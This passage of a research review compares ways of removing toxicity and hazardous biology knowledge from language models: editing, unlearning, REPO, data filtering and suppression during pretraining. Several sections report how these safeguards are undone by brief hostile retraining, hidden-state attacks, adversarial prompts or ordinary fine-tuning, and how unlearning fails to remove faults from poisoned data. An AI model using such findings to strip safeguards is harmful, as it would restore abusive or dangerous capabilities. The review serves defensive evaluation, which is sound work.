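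A test on 50 items used DINM with ten editing steps and a learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, of 5 × 10⁻⁴. Unsafe replies almost disappeared, but Llama3-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-7B wrote almost nothing but repetitions. Only Qwen2-7B gave safe replies without noticeable repetition.

Wang and colleagues had reported 96.8% safe replies for Mistral-7B after DINM. Some of those replies may also have been loops. The new result doesn't show that most of them were, because the number of loops depends on the settings.

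Dong and colleagues then tried learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ and from 1 to 15 steps. On Mistral-7B, high rates removed nearly all unsafe replies but made the text highly repetitive. At low rates, extra steps gradually reduced unsafe replies and increased repetition, but the improvement in safety soon levelled off. The other models showed similar trends, except for Qwen2-7B with DINM, though Qwen2-7B's text also became repetitive after FT-M.

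They therefore choose the settings with the fewest failures, counting both unsafe and repetitive replies. In an invented example, a strong edit leaves no unsafe replies and 45 repetitive ones out of 50, while a gentle edit leaves 12 unsafe and 3 repetitive. The strong edit is safer, but it has 45 failures and the gentle edit has 15. For Mistral-7B, they chose a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and two steps, a much weaker edit than in the 50-item test. For Qwen2-7B, they chose 5 × 10⁻⁴ and 13 steps, a slightly stronger edit than in that test.

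A failure count gives a looping output the same weight as instructions for a crime. Many developers would not consider them equally bad, so a study should also report the number of each.

### Several behaviours and nine languages

A developer usually wants to remove more than one behaviour. Dong and colleagues used DINM to edit each model on ten unsafe items in sequence, keeping all earlier edits, and tested it on all ten after every edit. If the edits did not interfere with one another, failures would fall steadily.

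| Model | 50 items, strong DINM edit | Ten DINM edits in a row, tuned settings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | Noticeable repetition | Failures fall steadily |
| Llama3-8B | Almost only repetition | Severe repetition |
| Ministral-8B | Almost only repetition | No repetition, but more unsafe replies |
| Mistral-7B | Almost only repetition | Severe repetition |
| Qwen2-7B | No noticeable repetition | Worsens after eight edits |
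| Qwen3-8B | Noticeable repetition | Severe repetition |

A rise of one or two failures means little with ten items and a single random order. The severe repetition in three of the six models is harder to attribute to chance, and ten items is few compared with the 1,298 toxic prompts that Das and colleagues edited in GPT-2 XL. DINM might do better if trained on all ten items together, which this test did not include.

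For the language test, Dong and colleagues assembled 100 items in English and translated them into Spanish, French, Chinese, Bengali, Hindi, Thai, Malay and Vietnamese. Two people also labelled some of Qwen2-7B's replies. The table shows the number of unsafe replies out of 100.

| Method | Language of the edit | Language of the test | Before | After, by classifier | After, by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
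| DINM | English | English | 84 | 7 | 3 |
| DINM | Chinese | Chinese | 86 | 5 | 3 |
| DINM | English | Chinese | 86 | 3 | 2 |
| FT-M | English | English | 84 | 31 | 29 |
| FT-M | Chinese | Chinese | 86 | 82 | 82 |
| FT-M | English | Chinese | 86 | 41 | 41 |

Qwen2-7B with DINM was the only combination that worked consistently in all nine languages and on new questions and attacks. With the other models, DINM was much less effective, particularly in Bengali and Hindi, and it made Ministral-8B less safe in some languages. For most models, edits made in English did little to improve safety in other languages.

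Oddly, with FT-M, an edit in English improved the Chinese replies far more than an edit in Chinese did. The table counts only unsafe replies, and FT-M can make Qwen2-7B repeat itself, so repetition may explain part of the fall from 86 to 41.

The classifier's labels matched the human labels at least 95% of the time. But Dong and colleagues chose Qwen2-7B for this check because it repeats itself least, so the result is weak evidence that the classifier is accurate for models whose output broke down.

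### What perplexity misses

Most studies of toxicity use perplexity to detect a broken model. Whether it does so depends on the text on which they measure it.

Perplexity on ordinary text, such as Wikipedia articles, detects broad damage, as it did after Beniwal and Singh's strongest edit to Llama-3.2-3B. In this test, however, the model never continues from its own mistakes, and the text contains none of the prompts that might start a loop. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues compared weight edits with steering at equal perplexity, but models matched this way may still differ in how usable their replies are.

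If the removal worked, the model's perplexity on toxic text should rise. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, trained models until a small classifier could hardly distinguish their hidden states on toxic continuations from those on harmless ones. In GPT-2 Small, this raised perplexity on toxic continuations from 18.1 to 70.8, so each toxic token had on average about a quarter of its former probability. Perplexity on Wikipedia text barely changed, from 28.0 to 28.2. This second measurement is needed because perplexity on toxic text would also rise if the training had simply broken the model.

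The remaining option is to measure perplexity on what the edited model writes. High perplexity can reveal a jumble of unrelated words, but repetitive text often has low perplexity because it is predictable. *DharmaOCR* (2026) explains that each time the model repeats a token, another repetition becomes more probable.

Suppose a model writes "car" 20 times. It gives the first "car" a probability of 0.01, the second 0.2, the third 0.6 and each of the other seventeen 0.95. The negative logarithms are 4.61, 1.61, 0.51 and seventeen times 0.05, which add up to about 7.6. Their average is 0.38, so

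perplexity = exp(0.38) ≈ 1.5

Suppose the model's normal replies have a perplexity of 10. If one reply in ten turns into this loop and all replies are equally long, the overall perplexity falls to about 8.3, although the model has become worse. The loops could also hide other damage, because the perplexity of the remaining replies could rise to 12.4 before the overall figure returned to 10.

In *Perturbation, Not Provenance*, Pletenev (2026) tested whether steering a model's hidden states could leave a watermark in its text. When steering pushed Qwen3-1.7B strongly towards formal writing, perplexity was only 1.15 times its normal value, yet one in ten completions had collapsed into a loop, such as "singular and singularly singular". Llama-3.1-8B scored the same texts at 1.13 times the normal value, so the low ratio wasn't due to the steered model scoring its own text. With weaker steering,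 perplexity fell to 0.72 times its normal value because the phrasing became more generic. Some stronger settings produced empty or repetitive text with more than ten times the normal perplexity, so looping text doesn't always have low perplexity.

Pletenev therefore also rejects any setting at which more than 5% of completions are empty or repetitive, meaning that fewer than half of their four-word sequences are unique. Twelve repetitions of "car" contain nine four-word sequences, all identical, so such a reply would count as repetitive.

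Adding a measure of variety helps less if researchers average it over all texts. *Open CDLM* (2026) mixed looping texts with texts stitched together from random pieces. The mixture had 25.3% lower perplexity than the reference texts, but its average word variety, measured as entropy, was only 0.11% lower. The loops had too little variety and the stitched texts too much, so they cancelled out in the average. Counting the broken texts individually avoids this cancellation.

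### Errors on fluent text

A classifier can also misjudge coherent text. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective and report that it too often flags African-American English, LGBTQIA+ content and slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Perspective also misses abuse. In one comparison, it scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. It reads only the first 501 characters of a text, so a long reply that opens with an apology and turns abusive later could pass.

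Newer systems have similar faults. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open moderation systems, including two current multilingual safety models, in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did worse than an individual native speaker at separating hateful messages from harmless ones that look similar. The more capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin script.

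Such errors can distort a comparison between two methods even when the same classifier scores both. Suppose a fifth of a model's harmless continuations are in African-American English, and the classifier wrongly flags 20% of those and 10% of the rest. It then flags 12% overall. An edit that stopped the model from writing in that dialect would lower the figure to 10% without reducing abuse. Some differences between methods in toxicity studies are no larger than this two-point drop.

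Models may also inherit a classifier's errors. Hartmann and colleagues argue that a developer who filters training data with Perspective removes a disproportionate amount of text by and about minority groups, which leaves the model worse at understanding them. If the developer also grades the model with Perspective, they can't detect this loss from the score. The risk applies particularly to data deletion, but the paper is a review and doesn't measure this loss in trained models.

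In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) studied reward models, which grade a language model's replies during preference training. On average, the reward models matched human preferences 4% less accurately for African American Language than for mainstream English. They also favoured replies in mainstream English when the prompt was in African American Language. A language model trained on such grades would probably learn the same preference, but these findings don't show how strongly.

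Weight edits could inherit a toxicity classifier's errors if the classifier is used to choose what to edit. Das and colleagues used Perspective to select prompts, find the phrase to which MEMIT attaches its change, and score the result. If Perspective rated "gay man" the most toxic phrase in a prompt, a replacement edit might make the model refuse when users mention being gay, and a deletion might make harmless words less likely after the same phrase. None of the editing and deletion studies described so far appears to have compared how a model treats different dialects before and after the change.

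### A minimum set of measurements

A fair comparison of editing and deletion needs at least the following measurements, all made on the unmodified model too.

| Measurement | Text | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, from two classifiers with different training data and from people on a sample | Continuations of new and reworded prompts | A change in the amount of abuse |
| Share of empty, looping or incoherent replies | The same continuations | Pseudo-detoxification |
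| Perplexity | Ordinary text written by people | Broad damage to the model |
| Blind comparison with the original model | Replies to ordinary requests | Lower quality that perplexity misses |
| Toxicity scores and refusals for each group | Harmless prompts in several dialects and about several groups | Inherited bias |

The two classifiers need to be independent. Perspective and Detoxify are not, because Detoxify was trained on data released by Jigsaw, which developed Perspective. With Perspective closing, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers with fixed versions.

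The unmodified model also matters for the second row, because unedited models produce broken text too. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), 6.8% of all generations contained degenerate text, ranging from 1.9% for DeepSeek models to 10.3% for Qwen models. The prompts were deliberately open-ended, so the rates for other prompts will differ.

A repetition counter also misses nonsense that never repeats. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) uses a language model to detect garbled symbols, meaningless sentences and replies that begin well and trail off. The model is told not to count coherent refusals or wrong answers as gibberish, so the test doesn't favour either approach. Empty replies need a separate count. In *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025), Llama-3.2-3B typically learned to end its answer immediately when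 asked about forgotten content. Some developers might accept an empty reply as a refusal, but it isn't a harmless continuation.

In the blind comparison in *Learning What to Forget* (2026), a judge scores both models' replies without knowing which model wrote them. An unchanged model would have a win rate of 0.5, and a much lower rate shows that the change has made ordinary replies worse.

### Tests of deletion

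Researchers have checked deletion for broken output mainly on facts and dangerous knowledge, and the results are no better than those for editing. In *RA²* (2026), models gave degenerate answers throughout a free-form test after gradient ascent or gradient difference. Gradient difference had been among the best methods in Li and colleagues' comparison on contract facts, where the score depended on word overlap with the right answer. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) shows models repeating single tokens after gradient ascent and whole sentences after NPO, although NPO was designed to prevent collapse. In the same test, models trained to answer "I don't know" produced no gibberish, which is a point in favour of replacement.

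The checks are less thorough for toxicity. When Hu and colleagues subtracted toxic modules from LLaMA-7B, they considered only models with an average repetition score below 20, based on four-word sequences. Pochinkov and Schoots checked MMLU and perplexity on Wikipedia text, Atil and colleagues checked MMLU, and *Reveal and Release* (2025) reports perplexity beside toxicity for Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. A model can pass these checks and still get stuck repeating itself after a toxic prompt. The coherence ratings for GPT-2 XL favoured deletion, but they cover about 100 prompts and one old model.

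Editing studies have gaps too. *Adaptive Detoxification* (2025), which compares a new editing method with DINM, measures fluency on safe requests. That measure does not cover the loops Dong and colleagues found, which occurred in replies to attacks.

Nobody appears to have put deletion through all of Dong and colleagues' tests on toxic text, with a range of editing strengths, several behaviours at once and several languages. The range of strengths matters especially for gradient ascent and the reversed MEMIT objective, where the developer has to decide when to stop. A developer who used toxicity scores alone to decide would favour a model that has already broken down.

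## Whether the content is gone or only suppressed

A model that scores low on toxicity and still writes fluently has stopped producing toxic continuations in the tests, but its weights may still contain most of what produced them. Researchers check for this in two ways. They train the model further, on harmless text or on examples of the removed content, and measure how quickly the behaviour returns. They also apply probes to the hidden states to see whether the removed content is still readable there.

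The return of a behaviour after further training proves little by itself, because almost any model can learn to write insults if trained on them. How quickly it returns is more informative. In Shilov and colleagues' experiments, the model treated with RMU regained its biology knowledge in a seventh of the steps the strictly filtered model needed, so it must have kept something useful that the filtered model never learned.

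Probe results require similar caution. If a probe can still recover a deleted phone number from the hidden states, the deletion has failed. But a probe that detects toxicity in a toxic text may only be picking up the model's ability to recognise abuse, which a chat model needs to respond sensibly to an abusive user.

### What fine-tuning and edits leave behind

Andrew Lee and others (2024), whose study Atil and colleagues summarise, trained a probe to find a toxic direction in a model's last layer, then looked for MLP value vectors that point the same way. Subtracting those vectors made the output less toxic. Training with DPO also reduced toxicity but left the vectors largely unchanged. It made many small changes across the model, which shifted its activity so that the vectors were seldom active.

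Facts allow a more precise test, because the researcher knows the right answer. Guo and colleagues used 1,567 athletes and their sports. They picked 16 or 64 athletes and trained models to name a wrong sport for each. In some runs they changed only the parts of the model that causal tracing identified, and in others only the MLP layers where the model looks up an athlete's sport. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes after every layer and chose the layers over which the probes' accuracy rose fastest.

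They then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and asked about the other half. The retraining data didn't contain those answers, so any knowledge that returned must have survived the edit. As much as 63% of the knowledge came back after edits to the traced parts, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

Random guessing among the three sports would get about a third right, so even a score of 20% doesn't mean that a fifth of the knowledge survived. If the figure is plain accuracy, a score below chance suggests that the model still tended to give the false answers it had learned. A replacement edit can therefore resist retraining without reducing the model to guessing.

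Probes showed the same difference between the two locations. Guo and colleagues trained the probes on athletes whose facts they had not edited, then applied them to the edited ones. After edits to the traced parts, the probes recovered the original sport from some early layers with almost 100% accuracy, although the model now named a different sport. After edits to the lookup layers, the probes recovered the original sport least often and the new one earliest.

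Location also mattered for deletion. In one task, the researchers removed the sport associated with every athlete in one discipline, without supplying another answer. They used masks that set selected weights to zero, both for this task and to repeat two of the replacement tasks. When they masked equal numbers of weights, masking the lookup layers gave the more robust result in all three tasks.

The retraining test was informative for only one of the tasks. When the researchers had edited all the basketball players at once, retraining the model on half of them revealed the answer for the rest. With a more varied set of facts, retraining restored almost nothing, whichever method had been used. The case for lookup layers therefore depends heavily on the results for 16 or 64 athletes.

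### Making toxic and harmless states alike

REPO, the method by Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, is an attempt to remove the internal difference between toxic and harmless text. Its training data consist of prompts, each with one harmless and one toxic continuation. A small network, the discriminator, receives the hidden state of one token at a time from the last layer and estimates the probability that the token belongs to a toxic continuation. Its loss is

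discriminator loss = the average of −ln(probability given to the correct label)

The discriminator trains to lower this loss while the language model trains to raise it. The language model's own loss is

α · KL(original model, changed model, on harmless text) − (1 − α) · discriminator loss

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The KL term is the retain loss, which covers every token of the prompt and the harmless continuation.

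A discriminator that gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.105, while one that can only guess gives it a probability of 0.5 and has a loss of 0.693. The language model pushes the loss towards 0.693 by making the two kinds of hidden state more alike. The scores for the next word depend only on the last hidden state, so a model that has begun a toxic continuation should then make roughly the same predictions as it would after the harmless one. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues present this as an informal argument.

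REPO falls between replacement and deletion because it uses the harmless continuation as the target for moving the toxic states, but never directly rewards the model for writing that continuation.

On toxic examples from the paired dataset, GPT-2 Small had an average Perspective score of 0.28 before training. REPO lowered it to 0.096, compared with 0.139 for NPO, 0.151 for DPO and 0.153 for RMU. Perplexity on Wikipedia text hardly changed (after REPO it was 28.2 in the paper's tables, but 23.6 in its text).

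The researchers retrained GPT-2 Medium and Gemma-2B on ten toxic examples each, then measured toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, where the unmodified models scored 0.513 and 0.486. In the table, "returned" is the share of the toxicity removed by the method that came back after retraining. For REPO on GPT-2 Medium, this is (0.294 − 0.206) / (0.513 − 0.206), or 29%. Circuit breaking trains a model to turn its hidden states on unwanted text away from their original direction.

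| Method | GPT-2 Medium | Returned | Gemma-2B | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPO | 0.206 → 0.294 | 29% | 0.215 → 0.257 | 15% |
| DPO | 0.224 → 0.357 | 46% | 0.244 → 0.304 | 25% |
| NPO | 0.230 → 0.377 | 52% | 0.439 → 0.461 | 47% |
| RMU | 0.363 → 0.463 | 67% | 0.356 → 0.579 | 172% |
| Circuit breaking | 0.332 → 0.678 | 191% | 0.412 → 0.402 | None |

REPO removed the most toxicity and, apart from circuit breaking on Gemma, lost the smallest share of its effect. The models with percentages above 100 ended up more toxic than they were originally, so the ten examples must have taught them something new as well as restoring old behaviour, which is a weakness in the test. The table has no figures for an unmodified model, or one trained on clean data, after the same retraining, so we can't tell how much of REPO's 29% had been hidden in the weights.

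Retraining on 1,000 harmless examples changed every GPT-2 Medium score by less than 0.02. On Gemma, the score after DPO rose from 0.244 to 0.304. The table gives the same figures for DPO after the ten toxic examples, so one of the two entries may be a mistake.

The researchers also tried attacks that leave the weights unchanged. On GPT-2 Medium, adversarial prompts barely raised the toxicity score after REPO (from 0.206 to 0.208) but raised the score after DPO from 0.224 to 0.660. An attack that altered the hidden states raised REPO's score to 0.308 and DPO's to 0.315. This attack restored about a third of the toxicity that REPO had removed from GPT-2 Medium without any retraining, which is hard to explain if the weights no longer supported it. On Gemma, the same attack had almost no effect on REPO.

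The strength of the discriminator also mattered. GPT-2 Small scored 0.240 on RealToxicityPrompts with a one-layer discriminator and 0.191 with a two-layer one. The stronger network presumably found differences that the weaker one missed, and an even stronger one might find more. Fooling one discriminator is therefore limited evidence that the difference has disappeared.

### Models that never learned the content

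Ten examples are a very mild test. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. They then subjected the models to hostile retraining on up to 305 million tokens in 10,000 steps. The models pretrained without those documents resisted this retraining more than ten times as long as models with the best existing safeguards added after pretraining, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

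The difference also appeared when O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats. Circuit breaking rapidly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on biological threats did not change. A company that adapts a model to its own documents could therefore accidentally undo a safeguard added after training.

A model can score above chance on WMDP-Bio, the standard test of hazardous biology knowledge, without knowing any biology. Each question has four choices, and always picking the longest gets 46% right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone. They also built a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. An attack on hidden states raised the filtered models' scores on the multiple-choice version but not on the version with separate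 ratings. The researchers suspect that the attack brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions rather than knowledge of biology.

Filtering failed when the information was in the prompt. The filtered models answered questions about a paper well when given its abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other. However, no combination withstood an attack that used both retraining and information in the prompt.

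O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing dangerous documents in the training data with false ones. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write subtly and blatantly false versions, which they mixed into the last stage of pretraining. The false documents seemed to slow relearning slightly, but they had no convincing benefit over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suggest that text resembling biology helped the models exploit patterns in the test, and that documents rewritten one by one don't teach a coherent false belief.

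### Suppression during pretraining

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) use some of the documents removed by filtering as negative examples. They pretrain on the filtered corpus and, after every 50 ordinary steps, take one step of gradient ascent on these documents. They use medicine as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, as Rathi and Radford did.

They measured how many tokens of medical papers from PubMed, a biomedical database, a model must be retrained on before it predicts such papers as well as an unfiltered model does. The table gives this number in millions. They applied RMU to the filtered model after pretraining.

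| Parameters | Document filter | Filter, then RMU | Token filter | Filter with suppression | Gain over document filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 3.05× |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 4.07× |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 | 13.53× |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 | 20.36× |

The gain from suppression grew with model size, while RMU's results stayed close to those of the filter alone. The side effects were modest. In the largest model, the loss on ordinary web text was 0.01 higher than without filtering, and the loss on biology questions rose by 0.59, compared with 0.44 for the document filter. The results across sizes aren't fully comparable, because Glarou and Jaggi used weaker suppression and a stricter token filter for the largest model.

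Every method eventually failed, and after relatively few tokens, since 2.09 million is only 0.010% of the largest model's pretraining tokens. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted about 3,000 times as many tokens as the largest filtered model here, but the different measures probably explain much of the gap. A model can predict medical papers better as soon as it has picked up their style and vocabulary, but it needs the facts to answer questions about them. Glarou and Jaggi found that the two largest models still had more difficulty with medical questions after suppression than after filtering, well after they had caught up on PubMed text.

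One of their side experiments shows that a large rise in loss can be about as easy to reverse as a small one. When ordinary training and suppression shared the optimiser's running averages of past gradients, the smallest model's loss on medical text rose by 10.99, which makes each token about 59,000 times less likely on average. With separate averages, it rose by only 0.47. The two models needed almost the same amount of retraining, respectively 1.62 and 1.66 times as much as the filtered model. Nearly all the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of retraining. These figures come from a single retraining run per model.

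Glarou and Jaggi also compared gradient ascent with six other objectives. Some of these trained the model towards specific predictions on medical text, such as a uniform distribution over all tokens or the predictions of a smaller model. None of the six gave a better balance between resistance and general loss than gradient ascent. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that ordinary training already supplies useful predictions, so suppression doesn't need a separate target. This favours deletion over replacement, though only during pretraining and in models with at most 224 million parameters.

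### Removing an output and removing the influence of data

Retraining tests show whether a behaviour comes back, but not whether the deleted data still affect the model in other ways. Yoon and colleagues use the term "derived capability" for an ability that a model gained from certain data and that extends beyond the examples themselves. Suppose a developer trained a model on mathematical solutions without permission and must now remove them. The model could refuse every question in that set and still be better at mathematics for having trained on it. By Yoon and colleagues' standard, the model must lose this extra ability too, unless a model trained without the solutions would also have it.

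As evidence, Yoon and colleagues cite experiments by Pawelczyk and others (2025) in which the forget set consisted entirely of poisoned data. These are examples that somebody has added to a training set to cause a particular fault, such as a wrong answer whenever a certain phrase appears. Nobody expects the model to recite them, so testing whether it can would not show whether the fault remains. Across several kinds of attack and several model architectures, existing unlearning methods often failed to remove the fault.

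Like poisoned examples, toxic documents can teach a model a general tendency, in this case to be abusive. The model can then write insults that appear in none of those documents, so blocking a list of known continuations could leave the tendency intact. Poisoned examples form a definite set, and removing them should also remove the fault, but a model retrained without the documents labelled toxic can still learn abuse from the rest.

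The strict standard is therefore a poor goal for a developer who only wants less abuse. Yoon and colleagues accept that a retrained model may still produce the unwanted output. They say that a developer who wants to prevent that output anyway is setting a policy, which needs its own name and tests. They also recommend comparing how fast a behaviour returns with how fast a model that never had the data learns it, which is useful in both cases. Glarou and Jaggi come close to this by using a filtered model for comparison, but the retraining results for REPO lack such a model.

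### From hazardous knowledge to toxicity

The strongest evidence for lasting removal concerns biology and medicine, and O'Brien and colleagues doubt that the result extends to toxicity. They tested models that Maini and others (2025) had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and otherwise harmful text. These models did not consistently resist hostile retraining better than unfiltered ones, and harmful examples in the prompt could still elicit harmful output.

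O'Brien and colleagues explain the difference with a hypothesis that separates knowledge from propensities. Knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the training data, so a filter can keep it out. A propensity, such as being rude or trying to comply with a harmful request, needs no precise knowledge, and a model can pick it up from many sources. This hypothesis fits the earlier finding that Olmo-1B still wrote toxic text after training on clean data.

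Filtering pretraining data removes detailed laboratory methods more thoroughly than insults, probably because the methods are harder to reconstruct from the unrelated text that remains. The amount of text removed doesn't explain the difference. The stricter filter in Deep Ignorance discarded 8.42% of the pretraining documents, about twice the share that Gehman and colleagues classed as toxic in GPT-2's corpus.

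Toxicity is also spread widely inside the model. Atil and colleagues trained a probe at layer 11 of Llama3.1-8B and found that it used many dimensions of the hidden state, with positive and negative weights, and that no small group of them dominated. They see this as a reason that removing single neurons is unlikely to be enough. Beniwal and Singh conclude that toxicity is dispersed across components and therefore hard to remove without fine-tuning, although they also describe early MLP layers as its main location.

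The difficulty of relearning also differs between toxicity and biology. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to retrain a model for 100 steps could easily continue for thousands more, so an attacker's main obstacle may be finding good data. The WMDP team reported spending over $200,000 on its dataset and test. Abusive text is free and plentiful, so this obstacle hardly exists for toxicity. Even if a method removed abuse from a model as thoroughly as filtering kept out biology, it would delay a determined attacker much less.

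### When suppression is enough

Users who can reach a model only through an interface can't retrain it or alter its hidden states, and the developer can screen their prompts and the model's replies. Yoon and colleagues agree that not answering is often sufficient when the aim is only to control what users see. That is usually the aim with toxicity. If a chat service's model almost never produces abuse, removing its ability to do so adds little, whereas a single leaked set of instructions for a weapon could do great harm.

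Suppression can still fail when users reword or translate their prompts, which Yoon and colleagues note is often enough to recover supposedly forgotten content. Later changes by the developer can also undo it. Yoon and colleagues cite cases in which a little more fine-tuning, or storing the weights at lower precision, revealed information that researchers had assumed was gone. A developer who lets customers fine-tune the model through the interface faces some of the same risks as one who publishes the weights.

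For dangerous knowledge, filtering the training data can be worthwhile even when users can reach the model only through an interface, because screening prompts will miss some attacks. O'Brien and colleagues add that a filtered model's ability to use information in the prompt can be an advantage, since the developer could connect the model to a restricted database only for trusted users.

Suppression is not enough when a law or contract requires the developer to remove the influence of particular data, even if no user ever sees the weights. It is also a weak safeguard against misuse once the weights are public, since the developer can't recall the copies. For toxicity, a realistic aim for a public model is that it stays non-toxic when well-meaning people adapt it. The 1,000 harmless examples in the REPO study are too light a test of this, because training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly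 undid circuit breaking in the larger biology experiment. A developer who plans to publish an edited model should first retrain a copy on a substantial amount of harmless text and measure its toxicity again.
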